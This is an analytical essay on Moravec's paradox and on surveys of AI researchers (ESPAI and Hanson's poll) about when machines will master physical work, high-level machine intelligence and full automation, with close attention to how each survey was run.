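A chess program can try millions of moves in memory and take them all back, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the damage. Small errors also add up over the steps of a chore such as laundry. Moravec's 1985 article *Robots That Rove* recommended mobile robots as the most likely route to common sense, but warned that the programs controlling them were difficult to get right.

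Suppose that loading a dishwasher takes 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and any failure ruins the chore, the robot finishes about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish 90% of the time, it has to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time, which means cutting its failure rate per step from 5% to about 0.5%.

The robot does much better if it can retry. Suppose it notices each failure, puts things back as they were and makes one more attempt, again with a 95% chance of success. A step now fails only if both attempts do, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The robot then finishes the whole chore about 95% of the time. But it cannot retry a step after breaking the glass, so the last column of the table assumes that one failure in five is final.

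| Success per attempt | 20-step chore, no retries | One retry per step | One retry, but one failure in five is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 57% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 79% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 99.5% | 90% | over 99.9% | 98% |

If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, unlimited retries would raise the final column only to about 81%, because roughly one step in a hundred would end in a breakage. A robot that can recover from most of its mistakes may therefore gain more from avoiding the few irreversible ones than from retrying more often.

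In practice, a robot's failures are seldom independent. If its camera can't see clear glass, it will probably miss the glass on the second attempt too. If second attempts work only half the time, a robot that succeeds on 95% of first attempts at each step completes about 60% of chores with one retry per step, rather than the 95% it would complete if failures were independent. Failures may also be concentrated in particular homes. A robot that fails at every step in one kitchen out of twenty and never fails in the other nineteen still averages 95% success per step. It completes 95% of chores without any retries, but none in the twentieth kitchen.

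The same multiplication applies to a 20-step proof, so it cannot by itself make movement harder than reasoning. The difference is that a program can often check and redo a line of a proof very easily. Some mental work lacks this advantage. Sending a payment to the wrong person may be as hard to undo as dropping a glass. Narayanan suggests that legal reasoning is hard to automate because nobody can give a program instant, accurate verdicts on millions of arguments.

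### Has anyone tested the paradox?

In January 2026, Narayanan argued that nobody had tested whether tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. Researchers have instead argued from familiar examples. He thinks they overlook two huge groups of tasks because they find them uninteresting: those that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs and deciphering lost scripts. That leaves tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, or the reverse, such as searching the web.

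Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each of the four groups. Of the 50 tasks that are hard for people, half are easy for machines and half are hard, so difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. If we drop the uninteresting groups, where tasks are easy for both or hard for both, the 25 remaining tasks that are hard for people are all easy for machines. The paradox then seems to hold perfectly, but only because of which examples we kept.

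Newell (1983) made a similar criticism five years before *Mind Children*, in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. He called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is relatively easy to automate and that the abilities people share with other animals are very difficult. He traced the idea to the years from 1955 to 1965, when researchers were dividing into two camps. One wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. The other described intelligence with continuous quantities, often in networks modelled on nerves, and worked on recognising letters, speech and pictures. Each camp took up the tasks that suited its methods, and the symbolic camp thought the other's tasks trivial. By 1971 the field's main international conference had decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. Newell warned readers that he was a partisan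 in some of this history.

These criticisms refute the general version of the paradox, which holds that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines. They apply less to Moravec's original claim, which compared perception and mobility with intelligence tests and checkers and did not address hit songs.

Narayanan has a separate objection to this narrower claim. Moravec had in mind reasoning programs like STRIPS, the planner that controlled the robot Shakey. Such programs work only in narrow settings with fully specified rules. They fail in open-ended settings because they lack common sense, which believers in the paradox list among the things that are easy for people and hard for machines. If so, only closed, chess-like reasoning was easy for machines. Narayanan also maintains that AI cannot yet replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research.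 This is the part of his argument that new results could most easily overturn.

### Did it predict anything?

The fairest test of Moravec's claim is what happened after 1988, because anyone can fit a rule to cases they already know. Some later events supported the claim. Machines beat the world chess champion long before any could tidy a house, and fluent chatbots arrived before capable household robots. Brooks wrote in 2018 that widely used robotic hands and other grippers had not improved in 40 years, and eight years later the only marked progress he reported was in suction grippers.

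The success of chatbots fits the paradox awkwardly, though. Moravec once listed language, common sense, seeing and hearing among the things computers were worst at. Erdil counts language as evidence for the paradox, because it is a new skill by evolutionary standards. Since the evolutionary explanation can fit both computers' early failure at language and their later success, it did not predict either.

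The paradox fails most clearly for image recognition. Vision was a standard example of the paradox until the breakthrough of 2012, and Narayanan observes that people stopped citing it afterwards. The paradox also fails for speech recognition. People have recognised voices for as long as they have had language, yet by 2018 Google and Amazon were already selling speakers that took spoken commands.

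Progress on legged walking is harder to judge. Humanoid robots now dance and somersault, and Brooks accepts that four-legged robots might be able to climb the stairs a delivery driver has to climb. But he says the humanoids have practised each routine for the exact floor and walls around them, and that they cannot wander through an unfamiliar place with a towel or a sheet of cardboard on the floor, which children can do. Robots can therefore make many of the movements that once seemed out of reach, but they cannot reliably make them in unfamiliar places.

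Moravec expected progress of this kind. His 1998 essay *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* estimated the computing power that each visual skill would need, from 100 million instructions a second for following a road to 10 billion for finding objects in clutter. He thought the paradox came from a shortage of computing power and would fade as computers improved. He was largely right about vision. But robots still don't have good hands, even though a single chip now has about as much raw computing power as a brain, if Erdil's figures are correct.

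Programs became good at seeing and hearing once they could learn from large numbers of examples, and mislabelling a photograph during training does no harm. Programs that handle objects have few examples to learn from, must deal with contact forces, and can make mistakes that can't be undone. These obstacles are a better guide to what will stay hard than how long ago a skill evolved or how easy it feels.

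In December 2024 Erdil used his version of the paradox to predict that AI would partly or fully automate work such as software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and writing novels and music before it did the same for the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He also expected AI to take on substantial parts of senior management, though people would still hold the posts. He treats a wide gap between typical and outstanding performers with equal training as one sign that a task is ripe for automation, because he thinks it means evolution has done little to perfect the skill. Violin playing might also look ripe by that measure, although it depends on fine movement, and Erdil admits that the measure doesn't always work.

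Believing in the paradox can also make people complacent. Someone who thinks machines are strong exactly where people are weak will expect the two to work best as a team. A contributor to the online discussion *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* replies that the era of such teams in chess was short. Narayanan worries about people who think that, because robotics is hard, there is no need to prepare for job losses or safety risks from robots. They could have said the same about image recognition in 2010, about two years before its breakthrough.

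## What do large surveys of AI researchers predict for physical work?

The arguments about Moravec's paradox come from a few people who have thought about it for years. ESPAI, the AI Impacts survey of conference authors, covers a broader group, including many researchers who have never worked with a robot. Its organisers have asked respondents when machines will be able to do physical tasks such as folding laundry, driving trucks and wiring houses, along with dozens of non-physical tasks.

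### How the survey works

In 2016 the organisers wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied (21%). In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the recent authors at the same two conferences, and 738 replied (17%). In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, offered each participant $50, and received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes both later rounds. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024, but the forecasts here come from the first three, so none is more recent than October 2023.

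Each respondent answers only part of the survey. In 2023 each gave forecasts for four tasks, chosen at random from a list of 39, so each task received about 250 estimates. The 2016 forecasts are less reliable, since some are based on as few as 24 people's answers.

Respondents had to say when each task would be feasible. The organisers counted a task as feasible if a leading, well-funded laboratory could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try, so a task can be feasible before anyone has given a demonstration of it. The four physical tasks on the list set quite different standards:

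- A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee.
- A robot without specialised hardware assembles any LEGO set from the pieces and the instructions.
- A two-legged robot beats the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets.
- A machine installs the electrical wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence description and the information an electrician would get.

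The organisers set a stricter standard for occupations, which count as fully automatable once unaided machines can do them better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither standard requires anyone to buy the machines. A robot could meet the laundry standard in a laboratory while every clothing store still folded clothes by hand.

The organisers put these questions in two ways. Half the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and the organisers fit a smooth curve to them that gives the chance of success by any future date. They use the gamma distribution, whose curve is

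F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The organisers choose the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points. They then average everyone's curves year by year and report the year when the average reaches 50%.

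That year is not the median forecast. Suppose one researcher expects a 50% chance of success within 10 years and another expects the same chance within 100. If both have the simplest gamma curve (k = 1), the average reaches 50% after 26 years, when the first researcher is 84% sure and the second 16% sure. The median of their two answers is 55 years. The average reaches 10% after only about three years, and nearly all of that comes from the first researcher. When the survey reports a 10% chance of some achievement by a near date, the figure may reflect a confident minority more than a suspicion that most researchers share.

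The gamma curve also has to reach 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that a machine may never be able to do the task. In 2023 the organisers recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years.

### The forecasts for physical work

In 2016 the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. Of the seven physical milestones below, only these three were among Grace and colleagues' headline dates for that year. The wiring question was new in 2023, and the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a forecast of 17 years for that milestone.

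The 2023 dates for truck drivers and salespeople are estimates based on their positions in the team's chart, which appears to list milestones from soonest to latest. For example, truck drivers fall between two tasks that respondents expected in 12 years. The last column compares the average waits in 2022 and 2023 among respondents who gave a number of years, excluding the most extreme answers.

| Milestone | Even chance by, 2016 round | Even chance by, 2023 round | Change in expected wait, 2022 to 2023 |
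|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | – | 2033 or sooner | 0.7 years shorter |
| Assemble any LEGO set | – | 2033 or sooner | 0.4 years longer |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | – | 2033 or sooner | 3.5 years shorter |
| Wire a new house | not asked | 2040 | not asked in 2022 |
| Truck driver | 2027 | about 2035 | 0.1 years longer |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | between 2031 and 2035 | 3.5 years shorter |
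| Surgeon | 2053 | after 2053 | 5.9 years shorter |

In 2016 respondents expected a machine that could replace truck drivers in 11 years, or by 2027. In 2023 they expected it in about 12 years, or by about 2035. All three occupations in the table had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, and so did 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the rounds. Respondents had become less optimistic about these particular jobs and tasks while AI research was advancing quickly.

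ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks then moved earlier. This shift was only partial for physical work. The surveys were about 14 months apart, so an unchanged expected date would mean a wait 1.2 years shorter. The expected dates for laundry, LEGO and truck driving did not move earlier. By contrast, the expected wait fell by 6.1 years for a machine that could write a bestseller and by 21.8 years for one that could replace AI researchers.

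The race and the surgeon did come closer, but both results are weak. They only just pass the usual test of statistical significance, and about two of the team's 39 comparisons would pass it by luck even if nobody's views had changed. The laundry result is also very imprecise, since the data are compatible with a wait that had grown by three years or shrunk by nearly five.

### Do researchers think physical work is harder?

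The physical tasks come late in the list, as they should if respondents believed in Moravec's paradox. In the 2023 chart, laundry is 24th of the 39 tasks, LEGO 29th, the race 31st and house wiring 36th, so all four are in the slower half. A random ordering would put all four there about once in 21 tries. However, the organisers did not choose the tasks at random, and four is a small number for judging physical work in general.

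The tasks that respondents expected machines to master last were intellectual. They gave 17 years for wiring a house, 19 for carrying out a machine-learning study and writing it up well enough for a leading conference, 22 for regularly proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 for solving a famous open problem. Erdil later predicted the opposite order, with abstract science and mathematics before plumbing.

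The ranking partly reflects the different standards set for each task. The mathematical tasks require work at the top of the profession, while the laundry robot only has to match an ordinary shop employee. A fairer comparison would be between an average electrician and an average mathematician, or between a record-breaking runner and a prize-winning mathematician. The race does require a performance better than the best human runners', and respondents still expected it within ten years.

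The questions about occupations all use the same standard, so their answers are easier to compare. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the median number of years until respondents expected an even chance of automation: 10 for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. Surgery requires very skilled hands and mistakes can be fatal, yet respondents expected machines to master it two decades before their own job. The 2023 chart also puts AI researchers after surgeons.

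The organisers also asked people to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. In 2023, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts, media and sport with 39. Building and repair work was not among the top five categories. Respondents had just considered four occupations, including AI researcher, which may have led them to think of their own kind of work. They also know in detail why research is hard, but may know very little about the difficulties of rewiring an old house. Brooks saw a similar bias in the field's founders.

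The typical respondent seems to think that handling objects is harder than most things software does but easier than original research, which is a much weaker belief than Moravec's paradox.

### Every task by 2047, but every job by 2116?

The survey's best-known forecast is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents forecast the full automation of labour, the point when every occupation is fully automatable. Both definitions leave out cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

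| | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

These dates make little sense together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. HLMI should therefore arrive at the same time as full automation or after it, but the 2023 forecast put it 69 years earlier. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

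Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. The possibility that matters most for robotics, which they drew from testing the questions on people, is that respondents include physical work when they think about occupations but leave it out when they think about tasks. The word "task" may suggest computer work, while "occupation" brings to mind jobs like nursing and roofing. If this were the whole explanation, the gap would measure how far researchers expect robots to lag behind software.

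The difficulty of physical work can't fully explain why respondents put the automation of all occupations as late as 2116. They gave much earlier dates for particular kinds of physical work, such as 2040 for wiring a house. They also expected machines to take over the job of AI researcher, a desk job, later than they expected HLMI, even though machines would supposedly do every task in that job once HLMI arrived. In 2016 the median time to an even chance was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for the automation of AI researchers' jobs.

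Some respondents may have answered a question about adoption, despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption." People asked about jobs may imagine offices and building sites without workers, which would require customers, laws and habits to change. Brooks's estimates of how long deployment takes would easily add several decades. This explanation fits the size of the gap well, but the surveys did not test it directly.

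Also, only the respondents who forecast HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other respondents may have allowed for wars or bans on research, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. For example, someone who saw a 20% chance of a disruption that prevented automation altogether would give automation even odds once its chance without disruption reached 62.5%. Waiting for that chance to rise from 50% to 62.5% would probably add years to the forecast, but much less than the seven-decade gap.

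The order of the questions may also help explain why respondents gave a later date for full automation than for HLMI. Before forecasting full automation, they considered four specific jobs and then named one they expected to be among the last automated. In 2016 their median forecast was 100 years for that last job and 90 years for all jobs. Full automation cannot come before the automation of a job it includes, but the two answers are so close that people may have based the second on the first. Respondents who forecast HLMI were not prompted to look for the hardest case. If so, the later date reflects more careful thought, though it could still be wrong.

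Curve fitting adds to the uncertainty. In 2016 half the group forecasting full automation gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their median answer was 3% within 50 years. That answer gives very little information about when the chance will pass 50%, so the estimate of that date comes mostly from the shape of the gamma curve beyond the last fixed date.

The 2047 and 2116 dates come from the same survey of AI researchers in the same month, so the gap between them shows how much a predicted date depends on the question asked. The gap can't be used to measure how difficult physical work is.

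### Asking for a year or a probability

People give earlier dates for the same event when asked for a number of years than when asked for a probability. In 2023, respondents who gave years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. AI Impacts found the same pattern in the median answers in 2016.

| 2016 round | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
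|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| HLMI | 40 | 1%, 10%, 30% (the last within 40 years) |
| Full automation of labour | 90 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |

For surgeons, one group's median answer was an even chance in 30 years, and the other group's was an even chance in 50. For AI researchers, the first group's median was also an even chance in 50 years, but the second group gave only a 10% chance by then. (The 40 years for HLMI began as a typing error in 2016, and the organisers kept it in later rounds so that the answers would stay comparable.)

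The effect is smallest for the nearest milestone. Both groups gave truck drivers an even chance of being replaceable within ten years and differed only about the later dates. Perhaps people have firmer views about a machine that engineers are already testing on roads, so the wording of the question affects their answers less. Near-term forecasts about physical work appear less sensitive to this wording than forecasts about all human work.

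Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate answers, so the organisers weight both equally. An average of 17 and 34 years is a reasonable compromise, but neither half of the sample gave the averaged figure.

Changes between survey rounds are more trustworthy than the dates, as long as the organisers ask the questions the same way each time. In 2022 the forecast for HLMI, with both forms of the question combined, was 37 years away. In 2023 even the group that gave the longer forecast said 34, so the wording cannot have produced all of that shift. Because format matters, it is also safer to compare the forecast for laundry with the one for LEGO, which used the same format, than with the one for truck driving.

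### Who answers, and does it matter?

About five in six of the people invited in 2022 and 2023 did not reply, so the results could mislead if those who did reply hold unusual views. The organisers tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely, as one about the future of AI progress, and by paying people to take part. They also compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

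These imbalances would change the forecasts only if the missing groups expected different dates. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts of HLMI did not differ significantly by citations or years in the field, but did differ by where people had studied. In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. The difference was larger in 2016, when those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

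In 2016, the Asian and North American groups disagreed more about some physical jobs than others. They gave similar estimates of when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, 10.2 years for Asia and 10.6 for North America. For surgeons, the Asian group expected 31 years and the North American group 41. For retail salespeople, they expected 10 and 20 years respectively. A survey with a different mix of nationalities would have produced nearly the same date for truck drivers but a noticeably different one for retail salespeople.

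Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The organisers take this as a sign that people with a cause to promote did not respond in large numbers. It is good evidence of that, but it also means that most of the forecasts come from people who had not studied the question closely. The typical participant took about 16 minutes to complete the entire survey.

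A more serious objection, for forecasts about physical work, is that few of the respondents are likely to be roboticists, since none of the five conferences and one journal they were drawn from is devoted to robotics. Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2016 survey, responded by citing a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked a wider range of people an almost identical question about HLMI. Walsh's median date was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for other AI experts, while the comparable ESPAI figure was 2057. Grace and colleagues concluded that their result would hold outside machine learning, but accepted that groups of experts might differ on other questions.

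Agreement about HLMI is weak evidence that roboticists and other researchers agree about laundry. The 2023 round allows a closer check, because the organisers compared researchers who had published at the two original conferences with those who had published only at the newly added venues. The two groups' dates differed by less than a month for laundry, about three months for LEGO and about a month for the race. Including a wider range of AI researchers therefore made almost no difference to the physical forecasts. Specialists in robot hands might still give quite different dates.

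A separate team's survey also helps show whether the results depend on who replied. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 round, and her colleagues invited 2,652 people who had published at the two original conferences in 2018, and 524 (20%) took part. In their 2022 paper, *Forecasting AI Progress*, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely well for humanity, the same as in 2016. Zhang's team also surveyed some of the people from the 2016 round again, whereas ESPAI invites a new set of authors each time.

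The hardest criticism to answer is that the forecasts are unstable. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation moved 26 years later, while the date for HLMI, which ought to follow it closely, moved one year earlier. By the 2023 survey, the full automation date had moved 48 years earlier. Part of this is probably noise, since only 97 people answered the full automation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The 2023 figure rests on 774 answers, so it estimates the average view more precisely, but the team warns that the narrower margin of error doesn't mean researchers had come to agree. Individual forecasts of HLMI still ranged very widely.

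Grace and colleagues accept most of this. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth. They argue that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes fairly accurate. But averaging only helps when the errors cancel out, and the form of the question pushed everyone's answers in the same direction in every round.

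## What do researchers say about progress in their own specialty?

The dates researchers give in ESPAI shift by decades when the organisers reword a question, perhaps because the questions are about events nobody has seen. Researchers know their own subfields first-hand, often from many years of work. Between 2012 and 2017 the economist Robin Hanson asked some of them how far their subfield had come towards human ability in the past twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. AI Impacts later put a version of his question into ESPAI.

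### Hanson's poll

Hanson worked on AI from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference for specialists in probability, and the talks there made him think about how far the field had come. He wrote in *AI Progress Estimate* that the demonstration that most impressed him was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing something important in the video, which he thought was good for such a hard problem.

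Hanson guessed that research on probability had come 5 to 10% of the way from its state twenty years earlier to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other people at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. He then asked researchers he met at workshops, talks and private events, and added their answers to his post. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) counts about fifteen people in total. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers by subfield.

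| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few people at UAI | Probability | 5–10% | Steady |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | – |
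| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slowing |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data | 5% | Speeding up |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Speeding up |
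| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Speeding up |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can follow | Under 0.5% | – |

Constraint satisfaction means finding an arrangement, such as a timetable without clashes, that meets a list of conditions. Kautz agreed with Faltings that computers had matched people at it twenty years earlier. Most of the other answers are 10% or less, and 5% is the most common.

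Hanson asked about each area as researchers had understood it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, people could define a field by whatever had worked since, which would make progress in any field look fast.

He calls his calculation an "outside view", meaning a forecast based on a past record rather than a plan of the steps ahead. The case for it is that people know their own field's past better than the future of AI as a whole. To predict when human-level AI will arrive, a researcher has to guess which discoveries remain in dozens of fields they have never worked in. Someone who has worked on robotic grasping for twenty years has at least seen how much that field has progressed.

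### From a percentage to a date

At a constant rate, a field that covers 5% of the distance in twenty years needs 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 10% needs 200. Twenty of those years have already passed, which leaves 380 or 180. Hanson concluded only that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries. AI Impacts' median for his poll is 372 years from 2020, which equals the 380 years implied by an answer of 5% in 2012, minus the eight years in between.

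The result depends heavily on the rate staying constant. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every ten years from now on. If a field covered a share p of the distance in the past twenty years, and its current rate is the average for that period, the time remaining is

t = 10 × log₂(1 + 2 ln 2 × (1 − p)/p)

| Distance covered in the past 20 years | Years left at a constant rate | Years left if the rate doubles every ten years |
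|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 27 |
| 10% | 180 | 38 |
| 5% | 380 | 48 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 71 |

A researcher who says 1% implies a wait about 25 times as long as one who says 20% if the rate of progress is constant, but less than three times as long if progress keeps doubling. The percentages Hanson collected therefore matter much less than his question about pace, which more than a third of the people in his poll did not answer or may never have been asked.

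"No noticeable acceleration" is also weaker evidence for a constant rate than it sounds. If a field's rate of progress had doubled every ten years, and the field had covered 5% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, it would have covered about 1.7% in the first decade and 3.3% in the second. Probably no one could tell those two decades apart from memory. If the doubling continued, the field would reach human ability in about 39 more years, compared with 380 at a constant rate.

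### What does 5% of the way mean?

Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how far a machine is from human ability. If a robot folds 90% of garments successfully and people fold 99.9%, two engineers who know the robot's history well could still disagree about how far it has come. One might say it has come about 90% of the way. The other might say a third, because the failure rate must still fall tenfold twice, and each tenfold drop may take as long as all the work so far.

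The answers in the poll do differ in this way. Cardie said 20% for language in 2013 and Kautz said 10% in 2016, which would leave 80 and 180 years to go at a constant rate. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, agreed with Cardie. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that programs had become far better than people at finding every relevant page, and that deeper question answering still had far to go. AI Impacts could not fit his full answer into its table.

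Norvig's version would be more useful to a company deciding whether to buy something, because a field that is 10% of the way to human ability may already have customers.

A researcher answering Hanson's question can remember where grasping stood in 1994 and see where it stands in 2014. But to turn the difference into a percentage, they must also judge how much progress remains, which they can't know from experience. So the question still has an advantage over asking for a date, but a smaller one than it first appears.

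### When one method spreads

A constant rate is a sensible assumption if progress consists of many small advances. But if a few large advances account for most of it, the twenty-year average depends on whether one of them fell within the period. Hanson, for example, saw steady progress in probability over twenty years but a slowdown over thirty, because the longer period included Judea Pearl's influential 1988 book.

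Something similar may have happened while he was collecting answers. The three answers on pace from 2012 were all "steady". From 2014 onwards, four of the six people who answered saw acceleration, and three of those four said it had come within the previous five years. (AI Impacts' summary still mentions only one of these four, but its table includes them all.) Neural networks had taken over image labelling in 2012, and their spread into other subfields would produce this pattern, although nine answers are too few to establish that it did. Of the two people who saw a slowdown, one studies human vision and the other works on constraint reasoning, which depends much less on learning from examples.

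In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that progress was unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for it to arrive without much warning.

The answers about language have held up worst. At a constant rate of progress, language research would reach human ability in 2093 by Cardie's estimate of 20%, and in 2196 by Kautz's estimate of 10%. But Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 ESPAI, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some of the best AI systems of 2043 would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. Language research covers more than expert conversation, and the survey answers are still forecasts. Even so, chatbots can already discuss most subjects fluently, which is hard to reconcile with human ability being most of two centuries away.

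The past rate of progress may also have depended on hardware prices falling faster than they can for centuries. In 2016 the ESPAI organisers told some respondents that hardware had become 20 times cheaper in ten years, and asked how much less progress AI would have made if it had become only 5 times cheaper. AI Impacts reports that the median answer was 50% less. If that is right, 380 more years at the same pace would need 38 more decades of such price falls, making computing more than 10⁴⁹ times cheaper, which is unlikely. Either progress will slow down when prices stop falling, in which case even Hanson's estimate of centuries is too short, or the percentages will climb much faster near the end than they did at the beginning. People who expect human-level AI soon believe the latter, and the poll results don't rule it out.

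### What larger samples show

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, dismissed the sample as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". ESPAI has a better sample. In 2016 its organisers asked some respondents which area they had worked in longest, and for how many years. Respondents then estimated how far the area had advanced since they joined it, as a share of the distance from where it stood then to roughly human-level ability "at the tasks studied in this area". They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time there.

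AI Impacts extrapolated 107 of the 111 answers at a constant rate, leaving out those who said their area had already reached human level. The median time to human level was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the time in Hanson's poll. Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and AI Impacts checked his suggestion that their experience might explain the difference.

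| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 years |
| ESPAI 2016, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| ESPAI 2016, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| ESPAI 2016, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| Hanson's poll | About 15 | 372 years |

Hanson was at least partly right. In 2016, an answer of 12% from a researcher with exactly twenty years' experience would imply a wait of 142 years, and 12% is just above Hanson's range of 5 to 10%. But only eight respondents had been in their area that long, so a couple of different people could have changed the figure a lot.

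Newcomers and veterans can give very different answers even when neither group is mistaken about the past. For example, a field might cover 0.25% of the distance a year for fifteen years and then 2% a year for five. A veteran of all twenty years has seen it cover 13.75% and would extrapolate to another 125 years. A colleague who joined five years ago has seen only the fast period and would extrapolate to 43. If the field then goes back to 0.25% a year, the remaining distance will take 345 years, and both will have been far too optimistic. AI Impacts thinks recent acceleration may explain the gap between the groups, but adds that newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen.

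The answers about pace point towards acceleration in all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare. The last row is the remainder.

| In which half of your time in the area was progress faster? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second half | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| The first half | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| About the same | 23% | 26% | 23% |

Four of the nine people (44%) who answered on pace in Hanson's poll saw acceleration. Majorities did in the ESPAI surveys, but over much shorter periods. Grace and colleagues give a median career of six years in 2016, and the median time in an area was five years in 2023. A typical respondent in 2023 was therefore comparing the previous two and a half years with the two and a half before that, which is weak evidence about whether a field will accelerate for decades. People also tend to join fields that are doing well, which may make the recent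 pace look more normal than it is.

For 2023, the same extrapolation gives a median wait of 19 years for a respondent's own area. Other respondents, who were asked directly, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 24 years and of full automation of labour within 93 years. Hanson expected his method to give later dates than direct questions, but here it gives an earlier one.

So the larger samples do not support Hanson's figure for AI as a whole, though the answers from the few veterans in them come close to it. The 2016 respondents also worked on different things from Hanson's. They had all published at machine-learning conferences, so they came from the part of AI that was then moving fastest, and none named reasoning by analogy or knowledge representation, two of the subfields in Hanson's list.

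Turning any of these answers into a date for human-level AI also requires assuming that it arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If a few subfields are enough, it could come much sooner. If every subfield is necessary, it won't arrive until the slowest one reaches human level, and Husfeldt's answer of under 0.5% implies a wait of about 4,000 years or more at a constant rate.

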